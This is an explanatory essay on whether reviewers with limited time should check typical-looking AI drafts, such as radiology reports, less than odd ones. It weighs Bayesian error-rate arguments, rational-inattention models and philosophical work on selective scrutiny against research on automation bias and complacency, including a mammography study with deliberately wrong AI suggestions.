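# Is it rational to check typical-looking AI outputs less?

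## What a reviewer with limited time must decide

AI systems now draft a lot of work that people then review, such as readings of medical images and changes to software. Checking a draft means comparing it with the evidence it should be based on, such as the scan, the source document or the program's behaviour. This takes time, and many reviewers receive more drafts than they can check carefully. They tend to examine surprising drafts closely and approve those that look as expected. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it may also be a bias, and a harmful one if the AI's mistakes look ordinary.

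*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafted reports on plain radiographs in live use across a 12-hospital system. The model typically finished a draft in three seconds. Radiologists then spent about 160 seconds per study verifying and editing, compared with 189 seconds when they worked without a draft. The drafts saved time, but the radiologists' work still accounted for almost all of the time spent on each study. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 44 hours for 1,000 studies.

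Hospitals have reasons to keep radiologists reviewing and signing AI-drafted reports. In a debate on chest X-rays covered by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, one radiologist, Dr. Hong, argued that AI can help to draft reports but is not ready to sign them. She pointed out that a model cannot take legal responsibility and that models still invent content for some rare and subtle findings. But the drafts may help radiologists make fewer errors. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), a preliminary study from the vendor Aidoc found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports that radiologists wrote with its drafts and in 4.4% of those they wrote without them. Reviewers can do better with AI drafts than without them, but they still have to decide what to check most closely.

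Large software organisations were also short of review capacity, even before AI agents began to propose code changes (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). If every change gets the same depth of review while the number of changes grows, reviewers start to skim, queues stall, or the team relaxes the standard. Skimming is also the usual problem in radiology, since a radiologist who signs a report has at least looked at the image and is choosing between a full comparison and a glance.

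### Why some errors look typical

An output is *typical-looking*, or plausible, if it matches what the reviewer expected before checking it, and *odd* if it surprises the reviewer before the check. Some wrong outputs are odd. For example, the review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists anatomical structures that do not exist in the image, and a radiologist who sees one in a draft has good reason to look again. But the same review defines hallucination as output that is clinically coherent and factually wrong, and errors are hard to notice when they are coherent.

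Part of the explanation is how the models learn. A vision-language model takes in an image and a question and answers in text. Its training data consist overwhelmingly of ordinary cases, so it learns strong statistical expectations, called *priors*, about what goes with what. Priors let a model answer correctly from a blurred or partial image, because the usual answer is usually right, but they do harm when the image shows an exception. A model makes a *prior-driven error* when it reports what is usual instead of what is in the image or text it was given.

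About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys have grown together at their lower ends. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) showed vision-language models images of patients with a single fused kidney, and in 96% of cases the models reported two separate ones. Poor images do not explain this, because three medical students answered 83% of the questions about unusual anatomy correctly across the whole test, well ahead of every model. Leading models also rarely expressed doubt, choosing "Unsure" for only 2.5% of the unusual images when the researchers offered it as an answer.

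Suppose a model answers "two separate kidneys" for every patient. About two in 1,000 people have a horseshoe kidney, so, leaving other variants aside, the model is right about 998 times in 1,000. But its wrong answers are worded exactly like its right ones, so a reviewer who opens only the surprising reports will never find the errors.

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict the likely ending of a sentence, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. Models were more likely to answer from the image when the picture was clearer, and less likely when they had a stronger prior for the usual ending. Both effects showed up reliably in ten of the eleven models, and the effect of clarity also appeared in three commercial models from 2026. But together the two factors accounted for only 3 to 10%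 of the variation between cases, too little to predict which answers will be wrong. A reviewer can't tell from the wording either, because, as Vankadaru and DuTell point out, the answer is fluent whether or not it reflects the picture.

A model's tendency to write what is typical can affect a whole report. Most possible findings are absent from any one CT scan, so a sentence saying that something looks normal is usually right, and training a model to predict radiologists' wording rewards it for writing such sentences. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems that write reports on chest CT scans. The system that scored best on a standard measure of overlap with radiologists' text detected none of the abnormalities in the rarest quarter.

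These tests concentrate on difficult or unusual cases, so their failure rates do not apply to everyday work, and how many of an AI's ordinary errors look typical is a separate empirical question. The tests do show that the mechanism exists, and they suggest why it is a problem for reviewers. Like the model, a radiologist has learned mostly from patients with two kidneys, so the answer the model falls back on is often the one the reviewer already had in mind.

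Errors that come from a model's prior don't always look typical. If the patient's record mentions a horseshoe kidney, a draft that reports two normal kidneys will look odd to anyone who has read the record. Typical-looking errors can also have other causes. For example, a draft that places a nodule in the left lung when it is in the right, or gives its width as 6 mm when it is 9 mm, looks ordinary.

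### A thousand outputs and a hundred checks

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, such as draft readings of scans. To the reviewer, 950 look typical and 50 look odd. In fact, 38 of the typical-looking outputs and 20 of the odd-looking ones are wrong. The reviewer's *review budget*, the number of checks available for the batch, is 100.

| Group | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate | Share of all errors |
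|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical-looking | 950 | 38 | 4% | 66% |
| Odd | 50 | 20 | 40% | 34% |
| All | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% | 100% |

The counts are invented, but the overall error rate is realistic. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one critical error in 4.6% of the reports written by an AI system and 3.0% of those written by radiologists. Around 12% of the AI reports had an error of any severity.

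The last two columns of the table rank the two groups differently, and much of the disagreement about selective checking comes from looking at only one column. The *error rate* of a group is the fraction of its outputs that are wrong, and it is ten times as high for the odd outputs as for the typical-looking ones. The *share of errors* is the fraction of all errors that fall in the group, and the typical-looking outputs account for almost two-thirds. They have a lower error rate but a larger share of the errors because there are nineteen times as many of them.

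The reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, some of which look odd, but doesn't know the counts (38 and 20) or the rates (4% and 40%) unless someone has measured them. Whatever the reviewer decides, 900 outputs will go out unchecked. Even if the reviewer spent the whole budget on typical-looking outputs, 850 of those would go unchecked.

### What makes a check worth its time

Whether a check is worth making depends on the chance that the output is wrong, the chance that the check would find the error, the chance that the error would otherwise go uncaught, the loss it would cause, and the time the check takes.

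People who defend checking odd outputs first are usually thinking of the chance that an output is wrong. In the example, that chance is 40% for an odd output and 4% for a typical-looking one.

A reviewer who checks an output may still miss the error, depending on how much effort they make. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who hands tasks to an AI system, assumes that a worker who makes no effort detects no errors, and that each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. A common formula with this shape is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort, from 0 to 1, and α is the worker's skill at spotting errors. If α is 2, half of the full effort catches about 63% of the errors and full effort about 86%. The kind of effort also matters. Rereading a draft to see if it makes sense may expose a garbled sentence, but a draft with a prior-driven error does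 make sense, so the reviewer has to check it against the image.

A check also achieves little if something else would have caught the error. A compiler rejects certain programming mistakes whether or not a person reads the code, and a surgeon planning a kidney operation may well notice a horseshoe kidney missing from the report. A reviewer's time is best spent on errors that nothing else would catch.

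Some errors do far more harm than others. The reviewers who graded reports for Huang and colleagues classed a finding as critical if getting it wrong would change the patient's immediate treatment. For software, Jarmak also considers reversibility, since a mistake that a team can undo tomorrow does less harm than one it can't undo. Besides time, a check may require scarce expertise or another team's cooperation, so a test that runs in seconds can still be hard to arrange.

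The *value of a check* is the loss it is expected to prevent. It depends on how likely the output is to contain an error, how likely the check is to find it, how likely the error is to escape everyone else, and how much damage it would do. The reviewer must weigh this value against the time the check takes. In the simplest version of the example, every check takes equally long and finds any error there is, nobody else would catch what the reviewer misses, and all errors do the same damage. The two groups then differ only in their chance of error, so the odd outputs should be checked first. These conditions rarely all hold in real work. If the errors in typical-looking outputs were missed tumours and those in odd outputs were clumsy phrases, the missed tumours could easily do more than ten times the damage. That would outweigh the tenfold difference in error rate, and the typical-looking outputs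 should then be checked first.

### Three meanings of "rational"

People who ask whether it is rational to check typical-looking outputs less can mean three different things.

Someone who asks whether it is rational to check typical-looking outputs less may be asking whether the reviewer's beliefs fit the evidence. A reviewer who thinks that one typical-looking output in 200 is wrong, when the true figure is one in 25, has a false belief. Whether that belief is also irrational depends on what the reviewer has had the chance to learn, and someone who never checks typical-looking outputs gets very little evidence about them.

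The question may also be whether checking serves the reviewer's own aims, such as finishing the day's work, avoiding blame, and perhaps earning more by reading more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* treats workers as rational in this sense, choosing how much to verify based on what they personally stand to gain or lose.

The question may instead concern the people who depend on the review, such as the patient, the hospital or the software's users. In the same mathematical model, the institution has its own payoff. It gains from tasks that succeed and bears part of the cost of the worker's effort. The level of checking that suits the worker may not suit the institution.

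A reviewer's behaviour can be rational in any of these senses without being rational in the others. A radiologist whose pay depends on the number of reports she signs may know the 4% figure exactly and still approve typical-looking drafts without checking them, because a missed finding rarely has consequences for her. Her beliefs are accurate and her effort serves her aims, but her patients are worse off. A colleague might wrongly believe that typical-looking drafts never contain errors, yet use his few checks on the same drafts a well-informed reviewer would have chosen.

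### The two positions

Defenders of checking typical-looking outputs less hold that surprising outputs are more often wrong, so a minute spent checking one prevents more harm than a minute spent on an output that looks right. They conclude that a reviewer who cannot check everything should start with the surprising outputs, and that errors missed among the rest result from limited time rather than faulty judgement.

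Critics argue that reviewers pass typical-looking outputs because the outputs match what they already think, without knowing how often such outputs are wrong. This brings the habit close to *automation bias*, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as accepting what an automated system recommends and disregarding information that contradicts it. Critics also argue that when the AI's errors look typical, the habit leads reviewers to give less scrutiny to the outputs that contain most of the errors.

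## The case that checking typical outputs less is rational

Defenders of checking typical outputs less argue that if wrong outputs look odd more often than correct ones do, a typical look is evidence that an output is correct. A reviewer who ignores this evidence wastes information that takes almost no effort to collect.

### How much a typical look tells the reviewer

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives how much an output's typical look should change the odds that it is wrong. These odds are the chance that the output is wrong divided by the chance that it is correct. To revise them, the reviewer multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often wrong outputs look typical divided by how often correct ones do.

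In the example of 1,000 outputs, 58 are wrong and 942 are correct. Before the reviewer sees how an output looks, the chance of an error is therefore 5.8%, and the odds are about 1 to 16. Among the wrong outputs 65.5% look typical (38 of 58), and among the correct ones 96.8% do (912 of 942). The likelihood ratio is about 0.68, which moves the odds to 1 to 24, or a 4% chance of an error. In a single line:

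P(wrong | typical) = (0.655 × 0.058) / (0.655 × 0.058 + 0.968 × 0.942) = 0.038 / 0.950 = 4%

An odd look is much stronger evidence about errors than a typical look, since almost every output looks typical. An odd look occurs in 34.5% of wrong outputs and 3.2% of correct ones, a ratio of nearly 11, and it raises the chance of an error from 5.8% to 40%. Defenders of checking typical outputs less need only a difference in error rates between the two groups, and most of that difference comes from the odd outputs.

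Typical-looking outputs have a lower error rate than odd ones whenever errors look typical less often than correct outputs do. This can hold even when most errors look typical, as 38 of the 58 do in the example. If 52 of them looked typical instead, with the correct outputs unchanged, the error rates would be 5.4% for typical-looking outputs and 16.7% for odd ones, so an odd output would still be the better one to check. The order reverses only if at least 57 of the 58 errors look typical. To refute the argument, critics would therefore have to show that errors look typical about as often as correct outputs do, not just that most errors look typical.

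For the model that reports two separate kidneys in every patient, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a report's typical look gives no information about whether it is correct.

When the condition holds, a reviewer who checks typical-looking outputs less finds many more errors with the same number of checks. With 100 checks, a reviewer who opens all 50 odd outputs and 50 typical-looking ones will find about 22 errors, compared with about six for a reviewer who picks 100 outputs at random, assuming every check finds any error there is.

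### The price of attention

A lower error rate is a reason to check typical-looking outputs later. Whether 4% is low enough to skip them altogether depends on how much effort checking takes. Economists study such choices in models of *rational inattention*. In these models, a person could learn almost anything by thinking hard enough, but thinking takes effort, so they gather information only while it is worth more than that effort and deliberately leave many things unexamined.

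Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, applied this idea to people who make decisions with the help of a machine. In the basic version of their model, a person chooses between two actions, such as accepting or rejecting, and a right choice is worth 1 whichever action it is. Attention reduces uncertainty, and each unit of reduction costs an amount λ. (Settling an evenly balanced yes-or-no question completely takes about 0.69 units.) If µ is the probability, before any effort, that accepting is right, Boyacı and colleagues prove that a rational person makes an effort only when

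λ < 1 / |ln((1 − µ)/µ)|

The surer a reviewer is at the start that an output is right, or that it is wrong, the lower the price of attention must be for studying it to be worthwhile. In the invented example, the formula gives a highest acceptable price of about 0.31 for typical-looking outputs, which have a 4% error rate, and about 2.47 for odd ones, which have a 40% error rate. At any price between those two, a rational reviewer studies the odd outputs and accepts the typical-looking ones without studying them.

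A reviewer who pays attention to an output stops once further certainty isn't worth the effort. If the effort per unit of information is 1, that point comes when the decision is about 73% likely to be right. Before any reading, the decision on an odd output is 60% likely to be right, so some reading is worthwhile. For a typical-looking output the figure is 96%, already well past the stopping point. If the effort falls to 0.25, the reviewer reads both kinds and stops at about 98% for each, but gathers about seven times as much information from an odd output because it starts further below that point.

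These figures depend on the two kinds of mistake being equally bad, and in reviewing they seldom are. Passing a report that misses a tumour does more harm than sending back a report that was fine. Boyacı and colleagues also derive the cut-offs for unequal stakes, and in the example they shift quickly as the stakes diverge. At a price of 1, the reviewer should start reading typical-looking outputs once passing a wrong one does about 2.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A defender of checking less can accept this, since the claim is that attention should go where it prevents the most harm. But it means that a 4% error rate can't by itself justify skipping an output.

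In the same model, the machine supplies information that is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and the person gets it without effort. Boyacı and colleagues show that this information always improves the overall accuracy of the person's decisions, though it can make some kinds of error more frequent. This is a reason to doubt the common worry that accurate machines make people lazy.

A made-up case shows how both can be true. A doctor decides which patients to send for an operation that would benefit a quarter of them, and attention again costs 1. Without help, the doctor finds the records not worth studying and sends nobody, which is right for 75% of patients and leads to no needless operations. Then a machine correctly rules out two-thirds of the patients. Three-quarters of those who remain would benefit, so the doctor sends them all without studying their records. The decisions are now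 right for about 92% of patients, but the other 8% have an operation they don't need. The doctor was rational throughout, but an observer who counted only needless operations would conclude that the machine had made the doctor careless.

Machine input can also increase effort. If the machine had ruled out only half of the patients, the remaining cases would have been evenly balanced, and the doctor who had read nothing before would now have found the records worth reading. According to Boyacı and colleagues, this happens when people are most short of attention, for example because of time pressure or multitasking. The result supports the defenders' case because the people in the model put effort where it is worthwhile and don't simply relax when a machine is accurate. But it has little bearing on prior-driven errors, because the machine in the model omits information but doesn't report anything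 false.

### Searching harder for flaws in what surprises us

Philosophers have defended a similar habit in how people form opinions. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both sides became more confident in their original views. Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, points out that people in such experiments spend more time on the studies they dislike, rather than dogmatically ignoring them, and find flaws, many of which are real. This habit of searching harder for flaws in surprising material than in expected material is called *selective scrutiny*.

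Kelly distinguishes two ways a prior belief can lead someone to reject an argument. Socrates offers his companion Cebes an argument that human beings have immortal souls, but Cebes is sure that they don't. In the first version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he doesn't examine it further. In the second, his disbelief makes him read the argument unusually closely, and he finds that it uses a word in two senses. That mistake gives the second Cebes a good reason to reject the argument, and his prior belief only explains why he looked for it.

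A radiologist who deletes a finding from a draft merely because it is surprising resembles the first Cebes. The defenders recommend acting like the second, which here means opening the scan because the finding is surprising and rejecting it after seeing that nothing is there.

Kelly treats how hard to look as a practical question, unlike the question of what to believe afterwards. Having a flight to catch may be a good reason not to spend ten more minutes on an argument, but it doesn't affect how confident you should be of the conclusion, which depends on your evidence. A reviewer can therefore be right to leave an output unchecked even if they would be wrong to feel sure of it.

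Kelly's main example is science. Scientists spend little effort looking for new explanations of things that their accepted theory already explains, and a great deal on anomalies, the observations that don't fit. Few people would call this unreasonable, and Kelly doubts that a practice which serves science well becomes irrational when one person adopts it. He allows that the two cases may differ, since an established theory may have earned more trust than an individual's opinions have. This reservation is important for reviewers, because a radiologist's expectations about when a newly installed AI system goes wrong may rest on only a few weeks of use, while her expectations about kidneys rest on thousands of patients.

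Kelly also attaches the condition that people who know they scrutinize evidence selectively should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited. Suppose everything you know about a man called Leopold comes from a friend who passes on the bad news about him and holds back the good. You may reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn what your friend has been doing, but then you have to adjust. Selective scrutiny filters evidence in a similar way, because it exposes the flaws in unwelcome material and leaves those in welcome material undiscovered.

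The condition allows a reviewer to check typical-looking outputs less, but it limits what the reviewer can conclude from doing so. Suppose a reviewer opens 50 odd outputs, finds 20 errors, and opens no typical-looking outputs. The reviewer has learned that odd outputs are often wrong. The absence of known errors in the typical-looking outputs is not evidence that they are correct, because the reviewer didn't open any.

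### Dorst's reply from ambiguous evidence

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, thinks this condition is too strict. Many people know that they search selectively and keep doing it, and scientists do so as part of their method. On the standard Bayesian account, they must be making a mistake, because a rational person can't expect new evidence to push her opinion in a particular direction. If she expected it to, she should have changed her opinion already. Dorst argues that this rule fails when evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that a person can't be sure how she ought to respond to it.

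He illustrates the idea with word puzzles, in which you have to say whether a string like P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word. Once you think of "planet", you know that it can. If nothing comes to mind for P_G_ER, you are left wondering whether there is no such word or you are missing something obvious, so failing to find a word is more ambiguous evidence than finding one.

In his model, a woman called Haley has a few seconds to look at such a string. She knows that a fair coin flip decided whether it can be completed, so she starts out 50% confident that there is a word. If there is one, she finds it half the time. On the standard account, if she doesn't find a word, she learns only that she failed, and her confidence should fall to one-third. Dorst suggests that a string with a hidden word may also look slightly word-like, and that she can respond to this hint without being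 certain that she noticed it. If she misses the word but responds to the hint, her confidence should be two-thirds.

| What happens | Chance | Confidence, standard account | Confidence, if hints count |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Using the hints never makes Haley less accurate and sometimes makes her more accurate, so she has good reason to use them. Yet before she starts, she can expect her confidence to rise from 0.5 to about 0.58 on average, because it tends to rise a lot when there is a word and falls only a little when there isn't.

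Dorst then tested whether real people's opinions diverge in this way. One group received a completable string when a coin landed heads, and the other group received one when it landed tails. After several puzzles, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave evidence that was sometimes weak but never hard to interpret, and their opinions diverged much less. The result supports the claim that ambiguity makes opinions diverge. It doesn't show that the participants responded rationally, because that conclusion depends on accepting the model. Dorst notes that the experiment also doesn't establish that participants could have predicted how their own opinions would shift.

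Dorst argues that looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word. Finding one shows that it is there, but if you don't find one, you may have missed it. People are also better at finding flaws in evidence against their views, partly because they have practised answering it. So someone who wants only to be accurate, and has time to examine just one of two conflicting studies, will often do best to examine the one that challenges their views. In Dorst's simulations, agents who chose studies only for the sake of accuracy still ended up polarised.

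This gives reviewers a second reason to start with odd outputs, besides their higher error rate. If reviewers are better at finding what is wrong with a surprising draft, a minute spent checking it is more likely to expose any error it contains. But the argument applies only to searches that can end in doubt, such as rereading a draft for something that seems off. When a reviewer measures a nodule on a scan, or runs a program and compares the result with the specification, failure to find an error is much less ambiguous, and Kelly's condition applies in full again.

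Dorst himself points out the other limit, which he calls a tragedy. Selective scrutiny may be the most accurate choice each time a person makes it, but someone who had to choose one policy for a lifetime would expect to be more accurate by searching even-handedly. Hospitals and software companies choose policies in advance, so an argument that defends only the individual choices gives them little support for a standing rule.

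### Should agreement count in an output's favour?

The defence so far concerns where reviewers look, but they may also judge what they see more favourably when it agrees with their beliefs. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) asked advanced science students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of the parapsychology dispute, to assess research reports. Both groups rated the research as better when it agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general verdicts, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

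Koehler argued that a Bayesian might rate the reports much as the scientists did, so he didn't conclude that the scientists were simply biased. For example, suppose half of all studies are good and reach the true answer 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and are right only 50% of the time. A scientist who is already 90% sure of the answer should think a study 62% likely to be good if it agrees with her and only 26% likely if it disagrees, because good studies are more likely than poor ones to reach the answer she thinks is probably true.

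Lord, Ross and Lepper similarly thought their own participants were open to criticism only if their initial convictions were stronger than their evidence warranted. Kelly disagrees, because if you form a belief from the first studies you read and then mark down later ones for contradicting it, your final opinion depends on the order in which you read them. Someone who read the same studies in the opposite order could end up believing the opposite. A Bayesian can avoid this problem, but only by going back to the early studies and rating them again in light of the later ones. Koehler's calculation therefore doesn't justify marking down each new study as it arrives without ever reassessing the old ones.

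The calculation also assumes that poor studies err at random. If they instead report the expected result 95% of the time, whatever the truth is, agreement with the scientist becomes evidence against a study's quality rather than for it. A study that agrees with her is only 46% likely to be good, while one that disagrees is 78% likely to be. Agreement still raises the probability of her belief slightly, to 94%, because some of the studies that agree are good.

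A vision-language model that falls back on its prior resembles the second kind of poor study, so a draft that agrees with the radiologist is little evidence that the model used the image. The draft is still probably correct, because the usual finding is usually there. That justifies checking it later than an odd draft, but not counting it as a second, independent opinion.

### How much checking is too little?

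In *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued that missed errors, which critics of reviewers often cite, can't show that anyone was complacent. They were writing about people who supervise automated equipment, such as pilots and plant operators. Such operators have several instruments to watch and can look at only one at a time, so even someone who monitors them perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To show that operators were complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked at each instrument and measure whether they looked less often than that.

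In the invented example, the reviewer who spends 50 checks on the odd outputs and 50 on typical-looking ones finds about 22 errors and misses about 36, all in typical-looking outputs. Those 36 alone would make the reviewer look careless to an investigator. Yet if all checks take the same effort, always work and prevent equal harm, no other plan based on how the outputs look would be expected to catch more errors.

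*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate such an optimal rate. For a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, the model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By this measure, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the paper presents as evidence against complacency as the cause of their poor performance.

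This gives the defenders only limited support. In the same model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so in that simulation a good record was not a reason to look less. The participants also fell short of the optimum. Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard still applies to both sides. It rules out inferring complacency from missed errors, as well as calling a low rate of checking optimal before anyone has worked out the optimum.

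### Do people respond to the costs?

This argument would not matter if real reviewers approved AI outputs purely out of habit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They studied *overreliance*, which means agreeing with an AI even when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had found that people overrely just as much when the AI explains its answers, and some researchers had attributed this to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

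Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected a simpler cause. In many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. For example, an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer may take as long to work through as the passage. If explanations don't make checking easier, a person who weighs effort against benefit has no reason to check more.

In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in the earlier work. When it was harder, so that an explanation saved more effort compared with solving the maze alone, people who received explanations overrelied less than people who received only the answer. In two further studies, explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more. In the fourth, larger payments for correct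 answers also reduced overreliance. In the last, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to AI whatever the circumstances. They also suggest that a tool that makes checking easier should lead people to check more. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that instead tried to force people to think, using measures such as a compulsory wait before the explanation appeared. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI, but also fewer correct ones.

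But people can check less when checking takes more effort and still not check the right amount. The maze studies show that checking changes in the direction a rational model predicts, but not whether participants who skipped a check were right to do so. The studies also didn't vary whether the AI's answer looked typical or odd. They therefore support the claim that reviewers economise on effort more directly than the claim that reviewers focus their effort where the errors are.

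### What the position assumes

The most basic assumption behind this defence is that what looks odd to a reviewer is a good guide to the errors of the AI system in use. Reviewers mostly learned what looks odd from other people's work. A hurried colleague's mistakes may show up as awkward wording or a missing section, but a model's fluent errors lack these signs. A reviewer's sense of what looks odd may still help to find the model's errors, but less than their experience with people's work suggests.

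The defence also requires reviewers to know roughly how often each group is wrong. In the model of Boyacı and colleagues, a reviewer with an attention cost of 0.4 is right to accept typical-looking outputs unread if 4% of them are wrong. If the true figure is 10%, the same reviewer should read them, but the outputs' appearance would not reveal that the 4% estimate was wrong.

Another assumption behind the calculation that favours checking odd outputs is that a check is worth only the error it catches in that output. This is reasonable when errors are unconnected, but when they share a cause, finding one can reveal others. A radiologist who finds that an AI system has overlooked a fused kidney learns that it may have missed the condition in other patients who have it, including in reports that have already gone out.

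Finally, in these models the person who makes the effort to attend closely also gets the reward for a right decision, as participants in the maze experiments did. But when a radiologist reads a scan closely, most of the benefit goes to her patients.

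## The case that it is a bias

Critics of checking typical-looking outputs less can accept that a lower error rate justifies some reduction. They object that reviewers relax more than the error rate warrants, and that they then miss errors they would have noticed without the AI's help. Testing the first objection requires estimating how much trust the AI's record justified. Testing the second requires comparing the errors people find with and without an AI.

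### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied these problems in people who supervise automated equipment long before AI systems wrote reports. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and brought together automation bias and *automation complacency*, which earlier researchers had mostly treated separately. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than one should.

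Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they act on bad advice. A radiologist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the AI's draft doesn't mention it, and an error of commission if she signs a draft describing a tumour that isn't there.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention. A radiologist with a long queue of drafts is in this position, because every minute spent on one draft delays the next. But defenders of checking less say that people should ration their attention in this same situation, so complacency under heavy workloads is compatible with both their view and the view that checking less is a bias.

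The review's conclusions about experience and training are harder for defenders of checking less to explain. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. If checking less were just a sensible response to the time and effort that checking takes, you might expect experts to do it only where it was safe.

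A more recent trial gives limited support to the conclusion about training. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For some physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the others. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the problem.

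None of this shows how much monitoring would have been enough, which Moray and Inagaki said a researcher must know before calling anyone complacent. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson calculated such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). Their results give critics some support, because the participants who fell short of the standard had highly reliable automation, which is where complacency should appear. But complacency should also increase the longer the automation performs well, and these participants' monitoring improved, so they may just have needed practice at dividing their attention.

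### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for findings on breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions.

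The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed system credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Dratsch and colleagues then compared how often the radiologists chose the right category when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong.

| Experience with mammography | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
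| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, the moderately experienced group for 13 months, and the very experienced group for more than a decade, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category in fewer than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

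The inexperienced radiologists also trusted the system much more than themselves, giving its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that both inexperienced and experienced readers spent less time on each image as the experiment went on. They may have been relaxing or getting used to the software.

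The table supports the critics in another way. When a suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category, and so agreed with the suggestion, about 80% of the time. When a suggestion was wrong, they chose a wrong category about 80% of the time, and perhaps this was usually the suggested one. If so, they accepted wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones, and looking at the image did little to help them tell the two apart. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82% of correct suggestions and at most 55% of wrong ones, so their own reading of the image did make a difference.

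### How much trust had the system earned?

These results don't yet show that the radiologists trusted the system too much. They had seen it make ten correct suggestions in a row, and a rational person would have learned something from that.

A simple way to work out how much is Laplace's rule of succession. Someone who begins by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, and then sees ten correct suggestions and no wrong ones, should put the chance that the next is wrong at 1 in 12, or about 8%. Suppose that a radiologist would be right 80% of the time without help, that there are only two possible answers, and that the radiologist and the AI make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds that it is the AI are

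(AI's accuracy × radiologist's error rate) / (AI's error rate × radiologist's accuracy)

If the AI has an 8% error rate, the odds that it is the one that's right in a disagreement are (0.92 × 0.20) / (0.08 × 0.80), or about 2.9 to 1. The AI would be right in roughly three disagreements out of four, so a rational radiologist would follow it. But over the next 40 cases the AI was right only 70% of the time. That changes the odds to (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.80), or about 0.58 to 1, so the radiologist would be right in 63% of disagreements. Following the AI was therefore reasonable given the evidence from the first ten cases, even though it was the wrong decision for the next 40.

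A radiologist who formed an opinion of every image and counted disagreements with the AI might have begun to suspect the change towards the end. With 80% accuracy, a radiologist would expect to disagree with an AI that is right 92% of the time in about ten cases out of 40, and with one that is right 70% of the time in about 15. But anyone who looked at the AI's suggestion first and went no further would have had no disagreements to count, and critics can fairly say that this makes the habit hard to correct.

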